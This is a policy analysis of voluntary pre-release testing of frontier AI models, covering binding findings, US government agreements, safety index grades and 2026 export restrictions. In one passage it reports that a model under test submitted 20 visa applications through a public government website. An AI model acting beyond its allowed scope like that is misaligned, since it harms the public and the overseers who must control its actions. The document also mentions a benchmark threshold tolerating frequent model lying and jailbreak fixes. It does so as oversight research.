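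Even full access for outside testers wouldn't oblige the developer to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Evaluators need the escalation procedure so they can raise alarming findings without waiting for the next report.

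### How to make findings matter

The least demanding remedy is to let testers disagree publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Granting testers this right risks embarrassing a developer only if it ignores their advice, so the right weakly commits the developer to following that advice, provided the testers can speak before the launch.

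A developer could also publish a response to each finding. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. METR and others reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst harm a criminal could do by retraining the models. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

But OpenAI also had some control over what METR wrote about that response. METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a passage about how OpenAI had followed up on one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI had requested the removal because the passage referred to a confidential draft. METR said that its conclusions hadn't changed.

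For an ordinary launch, the developer could respond by listing every serious finding as fixed, partly fixed or accepted, with a reason for each. It could say whether a jailbreak works without giving the details.

A stronger remedy is to fix thresholds in advance. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls these if-then commitments. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help, and must delay the launch until it has done so. A company that sets a threshold early can't tailor it to a model it already wants to sell, but it can still choose a very lenient one. In 2025 xAI set a limit on a benchmark called MASK that allowed a model to lie in just under half of cases.

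The strongest remedy is to delay the launch until the developer has fixed every serious problem. As in the earlier example about publicity, suppose a reputation for commitment is worth 100 and testing costs 20. Testers find a serious problem in 60% of careless developers' models and 20% of careful ones'. This time the findings stay private, but each one forces a delay that costs 150.

| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
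|---|---|---|
| No duty to act | 20 | 20 |
| The launch waits for repairs | 20 + 60% × 150 = 110 | 20 + 20% × 150 = 50 |

If developers have no duty to act on the results, careful and careless ones will both accept testing, so observers learn nothing from their acceptance. If the results can force a developer to delay its launch, the careless one refuses because it would lose more from testing than it would gain in reputation. A binding rule can therefore let observers tell the two apart even if nobody publishes the findings.

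The careless developer might still accept the test and plan to break the rule. If the penalty for breaking it is *b*, the developer's expected cost is 20 + 60% × *b*, which is more than 100 only when *b* is above 133. The penalty has to be almost as large as the cost of the delay, and somebody has to notice the breach. Testers would at least need permission to say that a company had launched with a serious finding still open.

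### The developers' objection

Developers can reply that tests aren't reliable enough to control a launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, testers can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one if they prompt it badly, or the reverse if the model memorised similar tasks during training. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It once finished a round three days late and thought the delay improved the results.

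Strict triggers could even discourage good testing. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and any alarm stops the launch. The chance of a needless delay is then 10% for a developer that runs one test and 88% for one that runs 20 independent tests, which gives developers a reason to run fewer. They would also have a reason to hire testers who miss things. In the example above, a tester who notices only half of the problems would cut the careless developer's expected cost from 110 to 65.

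This is a strong objection to letting a single bad result stop a launch, but a rule could require a second, independent test after each alarm and delay the launch only if the second test confirms the result. The chance of a false alarm would then fall to 1% for each pair of tests, or about 18% across all 20 pairs. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework similarly let the company respond to a warning by pausing or by using more precise tests. Someone other than management could also approve the choice of tester, which would make it harder to pick a lenient one. Anthropic gives this power over its outside reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

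Unreliable tests are a much weaker excuse for not publishing a response. A developer that thinks a finding is wrong can explain why, as OpenAI did when it rejected some of the advice on gpt-oss, and still launch on time. Writing the explanation takes a little staff time, and a developer that has looked into the problem will find it much easier to write a convincing one.

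## Why have nearly all leading US developers signed up, and what does it show?

In the spring of 2024, few developers seemed to have let a government test an unreleased model. By May 2026, five American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreements with CAISI, the US government's testing body. The industry may have become more committed to safety in those two years, but signing may also have become worthwhile for companies whose commitment hadn't grown.

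### From promise to practice

In April 2024, five months after several developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments evaluate their models, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to a model. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without doing so, and OpenAI and Meta were about to launch models that AISI hadn't seen. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't go through separate tests in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

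That report may have been too harsh. People involved reportedly said in private that other companies had shared models too, but that they couldn't give details of unreleased products. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* says the institute's first published results came from models that were already public, so those results don't show whether companies had shared models before release. Haven writes that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promise, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had.

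Practical difficulties probably caused some of the delay. Anthropic said that its early work with the non-profit METR had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support. A company hosting testers for the first time has to set up secure accounts and keep the model running while its own engineers are still changing it. The second test should be much easier, so providing access has probably become less work since 2024.

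Google drew criticism despite a good early record. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without a system card, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outsiders, including AISI, had tested the model. That reply would be true even if AISI had tested the model only after its release.

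The table shows where the main developers stood in 2026. Most of the last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Outside testers named for a recent model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-5.5: AISI, CAISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others |
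| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Opus 4.7: AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not in the index |
| xAI | Yes | Grok 4.1: none |
| Meta | Not as of June | Muse Spark: eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio |
| Amazon | None announced | Not in the index |
| Mistral | None announced | Mistral Large 3: none |
| DeepSeek | None announced | V4: none |
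| Alibaba | None announced | Qwen 3.5 Max: none |
| Z.ai | None announced | GLM-5: the company says it commissioned no outside tests |

Meta is the best-known holdout. In June 2026 US officials were pressing the company by email to submit its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on the New York Times. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) describes tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. Meta said it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*), but it doesn't seem to have announced an agreement since.

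In August Meta released a model whose weights anyone can download, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to such models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for Meta's open models than for its rivals' closed ones.

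Amazon signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but CAISI hasn't announced an agreement with it. Reporters who call Meta the only major holdout apparently don't count Amazon as a major developer.

No one would expect Chinese companies to give unreleased models to the US government, so their absence from CAISI's list is not evidence of how committed they are. They could still use other testers. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The commitments' "as appropriate" wording allows this.

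### What developers gain

A developer that signs with CAISI gets expert testing at public expense. The savings hardly matter to a large company, but the findings can be very valuable. For example, CAISI told OpenAI about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI would surely rather have learned of them that way than through a criminal attack.

Government testers may also know about threats that a company can't learn about elsewhere. NIST says that evaluators from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. Some of them presumably know what foreign hackers are trying to do. The public doesn't know how much of this reaches developers, and only staff with security clearance could hear the classified parts.

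Goodwill is another possible benefit, especially for companies that sell to the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep getting federal contracts. But access doesn't guarantee contracts. Anthropic had shared models with the US institute under a 2024 agreement and still lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The Future of Life Institute attributes the refusal to concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up that contract is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to its principles than signing with CAISI, because a company without those concerns would have had little reason to give it up.

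Developers can also tell customers that government experts have tested their models. This may reassure a bank or a hospital, but CAISI publishes so little that a buyer can't tell a thorough test from a quick one. A developer whose model got only a quick test can therefore make the same claim.

Finally, developers that work with CAISI may be able to influence future rules. CAISI's job includes developing best practices with industry, so its partners can help decide what a normal test looks like. By July 2026 the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Cooperation might also help keep testing voluntary. Axios noted that CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before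 release. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but they may already have known what officials were considering.

### Why an uncommitted developer would sign

In the original example, the uncommitted developer refused a thorough test because it would lose 130 and gain only 100 in reputation. An agreement with CAISI requires much less, because the findings mostly stay private and the developer needn't act on them. Suppose the committed developer loses 10 by signing and the uncommitted one loses 30, while either gains 50 from the help, goodwill and influence.

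| | Committed developer | Uncommitted developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time, delay and risk | 10 | 30 |
| Help, goodwill and influence | −50 | −50 |
| Net cost | −40 | −20 |

Both net costs are below zero, so both developers gain by signing and would do so even if the agreement were secret and nobody thought better of them for it. This differs from the earlier example of pooling.

Observers therefore learn nothing from a signature. If they thought beforehand that 70% of developers were committed, and every developer signs, the chance that a given signatory is committed is:

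(70% × 100%) ÷ (70% × 100% + 30% × 100%) = 70%

An uncommitted developer will accept even a tougher test if the rewards are large enough, which is the problem described earlier with government contracts. A government might still be right to offer such rewards, since testers can also find dangerous flaws in an uncommitted developer's model.

The table's numbers are invented, but some companies have signed up readily. *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* (Dent, 2026) reports that within days of the June 2026 executive order, OpenAI said it would comply. A committed company might agree this readily, but so might any company that expected to gain more than it lost.

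### Has silence become too expensive?

The same facts can be read more hopefully. If nearly every leading developer accepts testing because refusing would look terrible, this may be an example of unravelling. Observers still couldn't tell which developers were committed, but that wouldn't matter much as long as someone competent was checking all the models.

This is a good reply to the claim that pooling makes the agreements worthless, but it only partly fits CAISI. Unravelling is supposed to reveal each seller's quality to buyers, but the public sees only that a company has signed and almost never sees what CAISI found. Developers have come under enough pressure to show their models to officials, but not enough to make the results public.

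Refusing can still be informative when signing isn't. Suppose 95% of committed developers sign and 80% of uncommitted ones do. If observers start out thinking that 70% of developers are committed, they should update like this:

| What the developer does | Chance that it is committed |
|---|---|
| Signs | 73% |
| Refuses | 37% |

A signature moves the estimate by only 3 points, while a refusal cuts it almost in half.

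That works only if outsiders know who refused. In 2024 a committee of British MPs asked the next government to identify any developers that had denied AISI early access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. CAISI names its partners but usually doesn't say which models they submit, so a company that held back its most worrying model would still be named as a partner. Outsiders would be much more likely to notice a company ending its agreement, so a careless company would probably hold a model back instead.

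Outsiders also need to know why a test didn't happen, since they might otherwise assume that the developer refused access. METR didn't directly evaluate GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, METR had early access but chose not to run the evaluation because it was short of capacity and already had a longer project under way with the company.

Meta's delay is harder to explain away. In 2024 Clegg said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute, but two years later Meta was the only company in the group without an agreement with that institute's successor. Meta did give outside testers a version of Muse Spark without safety training or filters, and they finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely. OpenAI said outside tests of its model finished only after broad internal use had begun.

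So Meta's reluctance may have been about the government or the terms of the agreement, and it should count against the company less than a refusal of all outside testing would. Because the negotiations were private, outsiders can't tell whether Meta was resisting a reasonable request or asking for protections that its rivals should have wanted too.

### What the scorecards say

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded companies from A to F in six areas. Outside testing before release doesn't get a grade of its own. It is one of six things that reviewers consider under risk assessment, along with:

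- the company's own tests for dangerous abilities
- how hard it tries to bring those abilities out
- experiments on whether a model helps people do harm
- independent review of the company's own tests
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

Reviewers consider how thorough the outside tests were, how much access the testers had and how independent the testers were. To judge independence, they look at the testers' ties to the company and whether the testers could choose their own methods, use the model freely and publish. Reviewers decide how to weigh these factors. On the grading scale, a C corresponds to "little external input" and a D to "no external review".

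| Developer | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F (0.33) |

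The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest, with one of the widest gaps in risk assessment. In the summer edition, the three leaders got the same letter grade for risk assessment, but the institute ranked OpenAI first, partly because of the variety of its outside testers. Even the leaders did badly on independent review, and none of the nine companies reported having outsiders check the quality and accuracy of its own safety tests.

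Developers that had signed also didn't always get better grades than those that hadn't. xAI received a failing grade despite having signed with CAISI, and Meta came fourth without having signed. Scores among the four signatories in the index range from 0.65 to 2.66.

But this comparison is a little unfair to xAI. Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025, about six months before CAISI announced its agreement with xAI, and the institute stopped gathering evidence less than a month after the announcement. So the index can't show whether signing changed how xAI tests its models.

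The overall scores also warrant caution. The institute relies mainly on company disclosures and admits that it struggles to tell poor safety work from poor transparency. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. Both count towards information sharing, so they can affect a company's overall score but not its grade for risk assessment.

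The grades are a better measure than the number of testers. Meta named eight organisations and got a D+, while Google named three and got a C+. Meta didn't say how independent its testers were, and one of them was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025.

### Commitment or resources?

Money explains only part of this ranking. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all very rich, but their grades for risk assessment were C+, D+ and F respectively. xAI can also afford testers. Money may matter more for smaller companies. Z.ai told the institute that its safety team had "10+" technical staff, who may have little time to work with outside testers.

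Testers' time is scarce as well. In its first year, AISI chose to test only models likely to match or beat the best. METR was too busy to evaluate OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 directly, so it probably wouldn't have had time for a flagship model from Mistral either. A company with a weaker model may therefore go without outside testing because nobody offered it, and its model may also be less dangerous.

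A developer's nationality can also affect whether it signs up. Most of the well-known testers are American or British, and some work closely with their governments' security agencies. A Chinese developer would have obvious reasons to keep an unreleased model away from them, however much it cared about safety. The index's reviewers still criticised Chinese companies for leaving too much to their regulators.

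These excuses don't fit xAI well. It is American, well funded and capable enough to interest the best testers, yet its card for Grok 4.1 listed no outside testers. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the company skipped the institute's survey for the first time. A lack of commitment seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap between xAI and Anthropic, though weak disclosure could explain some of it.

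The differences among the top three are too small to interpret in this way. OpenAI named more testers than Anthropic, but Anthropic has since let METR work inside the company. A developer can also get a high grade for testing while backsliding on other promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models came close to danger thresholds. Keeping those promises could have cost the companies far more than giving testers access.

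## Is testing still voluntary?

Observers can judge a developer by its decision to accept testing only if the developer was free to refuse. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model offline three days after launch, and developers have since had to take that into account whenever officials ask for access to a new model.

### How pressure hides commitment

In the original example, an uncommitted developer refused a thorough test because submitting its model meant a net loss of 30. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that officials will punish a refusal, and that the punishment would mean a loss of 200. Refusing then has an expected loss of 50, which is more than 30, so the uncommitted developer submits its model and observers can't tell it from a committed one.

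Officials can pressure a company to accept testing without threatening it openly, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its main product can work out the risk of refusing. But the threat changes the company's decision only if officials are more likely to restrict companies that refuse than those that cooperate.

Access that a developer granted before the pressure began is therefore somewhat better evidence than the same access granted afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024, when refusing would probably have done them much less harm.

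### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a review in three steps:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
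2. The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order calls this framework voluntary, and under clause 3(c) nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that this clause ruled out an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Yet the same section sets up a government test for whether a model has become dangerous, which is what a compulsory system would need most. A later president who wanted compulsory review would already have the test and could ask Congress for the power to require it.

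The test measures only hacking, so a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone grow a virus wouldn't be covered. The order also gives NIST, the parent body of CAISI, only a consulting role, and CAISI's own agreements with developers are separate.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, should assess the models, and that NIST should publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so the public could in theory wait indefinitely.

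The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework's publication, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview that bigger companies got. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. The White House doesn't seem to have published it since.

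This secrecy makes joining the framework even weaker evidence of commitment, because the public can't tell whether the review is demanding or very light.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders, "in collaboration with the US government", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

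On 12 June, Anthropic received a private letter from the Commerce Department. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. A worry about a jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also mentions a disagreement over a perceived security flaw.

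The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Froman in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in an article for Lawfare that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut everybody off. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his article.

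After two weeks, the government relaxed the ban and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases".

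Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for up to 19 days. If a new model adds 10% to revenue, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, losing it for 19 days would cost about $260 million. That is less than the $410 million cost of a 30-day review, so a company that cared only about money might have risked a shutdown of this length. But it couldn't have known beforehand how long a shutdown would last, and customers who had built products on the model would have lost it without warning.

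The episode also showed that clause 3(c) gives developers little protection, because it means only that this section of the order doesn't authorise licensing. Just Security's article argues that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory permit system that no law authorised. Export controls are authorised by law and carry civil and criminal penalties, and the government used them ten days after Trump signed the order. They restrict only foreigners' access, though, so a developer that could check nationality could presumably have kept serving Americans.

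Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In a post that day, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what export controls had done to its closest rival.

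### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but together the steps have the same effect as one. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calling the system "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements, apparently including the officials who applied them.

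Rozenshtein's legal criticism is that the government has enormous power to treat AI models as national security assets but no coherent set of rules for when to use it. The Center for American Progress worries that, without such rules, a president could hold back one company's model while letting through that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested, and that the public might never find out.

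Other critics think the uncertainty will help China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign sales. An article in *War on the Rocks* makes a similar argument but concludes that the United States needs a formal oversight body, because developers and customers could at least plan around its decisions.

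By contrast, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The policy's supporters can also point to how the restrictions ended. The government objected to a particular flaw in Fable 5, Anthropic blocked it, and the model was back in less than three weeks. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. A government that wanted permanent control over releases would have had little reason to lift the restrictions so quickly.

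Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It argues that this administration doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt, partly because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and review by judges.

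It goes too far in suggesting that the government was punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic had been sharing models with the US institute under a 2024 agreement, and it launched Mythos 5 in partnership with the government. There is no public evidence that it had refused a test. Meta, which had not announced an agreement with CAISI, released a downloadable model in August, apparently without any restriction. That model may have been too weak at hacking to worry officials, but a true licensing system would have required Meta to get permission anyway.

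Both sides are partly right. The government was responding to a real security problem, and its restrictions were temporary. But it has shown that it can stop a release without published criteria, and companies have to keep that in mind even though the restrictions are over. Officials are probably less likely to pull a model they have already examined, so refusing a review adds to a developer's risk. Because of that pressure, accepting a review is only weak evidence of commitment.

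### A British test blocked from Washington

Pressure can also stop a developer from giving access. On 9 September, news broke that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The first reports treated this as Anthropic's choice. eWeek wrote that "Anthropic declined to let Britain’s AI safety watchdog test Claude Mythos 5.1" and relayed a Financial Times report of concern within the British government. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

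Politico published a different explanation on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the request was meant to let the government secure American systems first, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

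The American official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That doesn't fit well with GPT-5.6, which UK AISI attacked repeatedly before its July launch, apparently while American officials were still reviewing it. On 28 September AISI published its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the request didn't keep every model from AISI that month. OpenAI may have shared that model before the request arrived, or after American testers had finished.

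The White House reversed its position in October, 17 days after Politico's report. Developers could once again give AISI early access without upsetting the Trump administration, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

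So far the reversal has held. The AI Security Institute (AISI) almost certainly had access to Mythos 5.2 before its launch on 9 November, since Mowshowitz lists AISI's testing among the contents of the system card. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that AISI tested the model with its hacking safeguards disabled but doesn't say when.

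### Whose decision was it?

The Mythos 5.1 case shows how badly observers can misjudge a developer when they don't know about a government's request. Suppose they think 70% of developers are committed. Without a request, 5% of committed developers and 40% of uncommitted ones would withhold a model from AISI. With a request, 95% of both groups would.

| | Committed developers that withhold | Uncommitted developers that withhold | Chance that a developer that withholds is committed |
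|---|---|---|---|
| No government request | 5% | 40% | 23% |
| Government request | 95% | 95% | 70% |

A reader who saw the news on 9 September would have cut their estimate for Anthropic from 70% to 23%. After Politico's report, they should have returned it to 70%, because the withheld model was evidence about American policy and almost none about Anthropic. These percentages are invented, but a large correction was clearly necessary.

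Anthropic could have prevented some of the confusion. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the government to widen access, but it declined to comment when Politico asked about the request. It may have felt unable to disclose a private conversation with officials who had taken its main product offline three months earlier.

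A careless developer could also use this kind of request as an excuse to avoid AISI. It could hint that Washington objected, and outsiders would struggle to check. Conner's list of open questions included whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the White House published the framework, a developer could no longer blame a rule that wasn't in it.

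Observers can learn more from what a developer does after the pressure ends. AISI had access to both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within a month of the reversal. A company that had welcomed the excuse to withhold its models would probably have taken longer to restore its critics' access.

### What developers can still choose

Although refusing the US government has become risky, most other decisions about testing still belong to developers.

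| Decision | Who controls it | What a generous choice suggests about commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US officials test a strong hacking model | The developer on paper, under pressure in practice | Very little |
| Whether AISI tests before launch | The developer, as long as the White House doesn't object | A moderate amount, because AISI publishes bad results |
| Whether private testers get access | The developer | More, because they have no power over the company |
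| How deep the access is | The developer, except where officials press for more | More, if outsiders can learn the details |
| Whether findings become public | The developer and the tester, except for classified results | A lot, if testers can publish freely |
| Whether findings can delay the launch | The developer, except where officials ask for a delay | The most, if outsiders can catch a broken promise |

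The order's benchmark doesn't cover tests for deception or for help with biological weapons, so the framework puts less pressure on developers to invite them. But the government could still press for such tests in other ways, such as through CAISI.

The order could limit private testing by accident. It doesn't define "trusted partner". If METR or Apollo counts as one, a developer that follows the framework closely might make them wait until the government's 30 days end. METR didn't have to wait to test GPT-5.6, but that was before the framework existed.

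Developers can also choose to ask for stricter rules. Just Security's article cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company planned to push for compulsory evaluations, because no single lab should decide alone. A committed developer would want careless rivals to face the same tests, but so might a market leader that could easily afford them. The article suggests that big companies may want rules that keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of commitment if the rules it supports would be expensive for OpenAI.

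### Could testing become compulsory?

Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress is deadlocked. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the September accord with six companies only "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

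The administration has been firmer about incidents. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, and that this was not voluntary. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The task force named no penalties for failing to report, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). It discussed standards for AI developers at a November meeting, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

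A duty to report incidents doesn't require a developer to let anyone test its models, though it gives officials another reason to ask for access. For now, state law is limiting developers' choice more clearly. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

If testing were compulsory, a developer's acceptance of it would no longer be evidence of commitment. Compulsory testing could still make AI safer, because testers would see the models of companies that would otherwise have refused. Committed developers could still show their commitment by doing more than the law required. For example, if a law guaranteed testers 20 working days, a developer could give them 40 and let them publish everything.

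Britain has so far preferred international agreement to a law of its own. In October its government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham made that call on 30 November, proposing a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

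There are good reasons for this order. The leading developers are American, and if Britain alone required early access, a company could launch its model there late or not at all. A British law could also require a company to share a model with AISI when the White House had asked the company to hold it back. But an international agreement may take years, and until then AISI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object.

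## What did voluntary testing of cars and consumer goods show?

Makers of fire extinguishers, cars and salad dressing have had some say in how much outsiders could learn about their products. Their choices are easier to judge than those of AI developers because researchers have had decades to see what happened afterward.

### How a voluntary mark became a condition of sale

The 1893 world's fair in Chicago was full of new electrical equipment, much of which could have started a fire. Insurers hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. Brady's *129 Years* (2023) recounts that Merrill then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. The laboratory began as a bureau of the national association of fire insurers, or underwriters,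 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

No law made manufacturers send their products to UL, but insurers could charge more to cover a building full of untested equipment, so builders had a reason to ask for tested goods. Honest makers also needed a way to stand out from frauds. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* links UL's label to a 1903 fire that killed about 600 people. Merrill had apparently noticed how easily companies could sell bogus fire-protection products, and in 1906 he started a label for goods that had passed UL's tests. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried it.

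Shops then began to insist on the label because they didn't want to stock goods that might start a fire, and many local codes came to require electrical equipment to be tested by a recognised laboratory. The US workplace safety regulator now keeps a list of approved laboratories, including UL. No general federal law requires a household toaster to carry UL's mark, but its maker would struggle to get it into a large shop without a mark from some recognised laboratory. In 1998 more than 14 billion UL marks appeared on new products, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

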